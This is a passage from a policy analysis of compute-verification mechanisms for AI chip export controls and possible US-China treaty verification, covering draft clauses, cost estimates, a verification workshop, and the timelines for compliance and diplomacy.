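> 3. A valid reply shall require two keys, held by independent organisations in different countries.
> 4. The maker shall publish the design and source code of the location mechanism. The mechanism shall not read, alter or stop the chip's work.
> 5. Every year, a laboratory chosen by the Bureau shall attack the mechanism and publish the results after the maker has had 90 days to repair any flaws. A levy on exporters shall pay for this.
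> 6. From 2028, the mechanism shall withstand an operator who holds the chip and controls its network. From 2031, it shall withstand such an operator even when a state laboratory is helping them.

Suppose a company in Malaysia has 10,000 chips and secretly sends 1,000 to China. The weak clause lets it sign a statement that doesn't mention the missing chips. If the exporter pays for an audit instead, the company knows roughly when to expect the auditor and can fill the racks with replicas. Under the strong clause, the 1,000 chips either reply too slowly or stop replying, and BIS finds out within about two weeks. To avoid detection, the smugglers would have to extract both keys from each of the 1,000 chips.

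| | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| What exporters buy | Audits, inventories and signed statements | Landmark servers, a second security device for each chip, and attacks by a laboratory |
| Cost for a million chips a year | Up to $10 million | About $65 million |
| What an agreement could reuse | Inventory formats and trained auditors | A chip register, a published design, a record of attacks and a procedure with two keys |

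The cost estimate for the weak clause assumes a $20,000 audit at each of 500 sites. The estimate for the strong clause assumes $12.5 million for landmarks, $2 million for the laboratory and $50 for each second device, with the second devices accounting for most of the total. At $65 a chip, the strong clause would add about 0.2 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip.

Other obstacles therefore matter more than the price. If a data centre's network failed for two weeks, its chips would be listed as smuggled. No manufacturer can be sure of meeting the 2031 standard, and if none did, BIS would have to stop exports or suspend the rule. Some foreign customers might choose chips without the mechanism, including Chinese chips.

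The committee's version of the Act is much closer to the weak clause in the checks it accepts, but its reporting duty resembles the second paragraph of the strong clause. The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so the department could write rules closer to the strong clause.

To adapt the strong clause for an agreement, China could hold one of the two keys, and both countries could run landmarks. The rest of the clause could stay almost as it is. The clause would still verify only where the chips are, not whether someone has used them to train a model beyond the limit.

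### Work that no compliance buyer needs

Export controls track American chips abroad, but not the chips in American data centres, which China would want to verify, or those that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers, which the United States would want to verify. Even for exported chips, the committee's version permits but does not require the Commerce Department to record each one's location and user. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

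Searches for undeclared compute have even fewer buyers, because domestic regulators can usually rely on subpoenas and invoices instead of satellites. Without such searches, inspectors can miss secret activity. In its early years, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to judge each state on a much wider range of information. An AI inspectorate would similarly need staff to analyse chip sales, electricity use and satellite images, and no company has a reason to employ them.

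Hardware that two rival governments inspect together also has no commercial customer. Examples include the network equipment and neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Avellar and Grunewald would ideally monitor sites with the tamper-resistant cameras that nuclear inspectors use, but these aren't commercially available, so they suggest an ordinary security camera with a built-in identity certificate.

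### Who proposes to pay for it

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for research to make the two highest AI Assurance Levels technically ready. Both levels depend on compute accounting, which an agreement between states would also need. Developers have some reason to support this research because they might eventually pay for audits at these levels. They have much less reason to support equipment designed for a foreign government's inspectors.

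At a workshop in Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, brought together about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits to plan equipment that one participant calls a "datacenter lie detector". They mostly agreed on a first version, in which a data centre would declare its work and devices outside the AI chips would record enough for a separate group of computers to check the declaration. Engineers could add the devices to existing data centres, and neither country would have to trust the other's chips.

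Small demonstrations could use parts already on sale. Programmable network cards would make experiments easier, while chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture are more secure. The participants wanted to avoid creating new ways to break into data centres, especially when confidential records move to the checking computers.

The workshop produced plans but no large budget, and participants thought a lack of money and skilled people was holding the field back. They also found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. This is a serious gap because Chinese engineers would have to examine the design of any hardware that both countries must trust, and preferably contribute to it. Charitable money could pay for joint research before the governments are ready to take part.

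The participants disagreed about whether working verification tools would change what governments do. Some thought the tools would remove the main argument for racing, which is that the other side won't stop. Others expected governments to keep racing because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. A funder who agreed with the sceptics might still pay for a demonstration, since the expense would be small compared with the consequences of having nothing ready if governments changed their minds.

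The public hardware programme that Ammann and Dalrymple want and the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would also be fairly cheap. The neutral data centre and a permanent search for hidden chips would cost far more, and only governments are likely to pay for them.

### Compliance dates and diplomatic dates

If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines, exporters will need a basic mechanism by about December 2027. A June version of the Act published by the House Rules Committee (2026) set the same one-year limit. Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take until December 2030 to require them. The EU's first high-risk duties also begin in December 2027, the Illinois audits in 2028 and California's compulsory registration of auditors in 2029. So most compliance buyers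 will first gain experience with these tools between 2027 and 2029.

Diplomacy could move sooner. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed later that month to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

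Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists his aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a channel for reporting serious incidents. None of these aims requires one country to check the other's claims, though joint work on testing could lead to a shared test that both sides run in an enclave.

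The publicly announced result was the promise about human control of military decisions. That promise didn't appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. VOA doesn't mention verification or say whether the dialogue held a separate session, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place, and there is no public sign that verification came up.

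If the two governments turned to verification in 2027, they would have enclave tests, early location checks and very little experience of compute accounting to work with. Even the crash programme that Harack and colleagues describe would have to start without the engineers and designs that compliance buyers might later pay for. If the talks took until the early 2030s, negotiators could draw on several years of audits and export checks. But by then governments might be about to lose their influence over what chip makers build into their products, according to Ansari's estimates.
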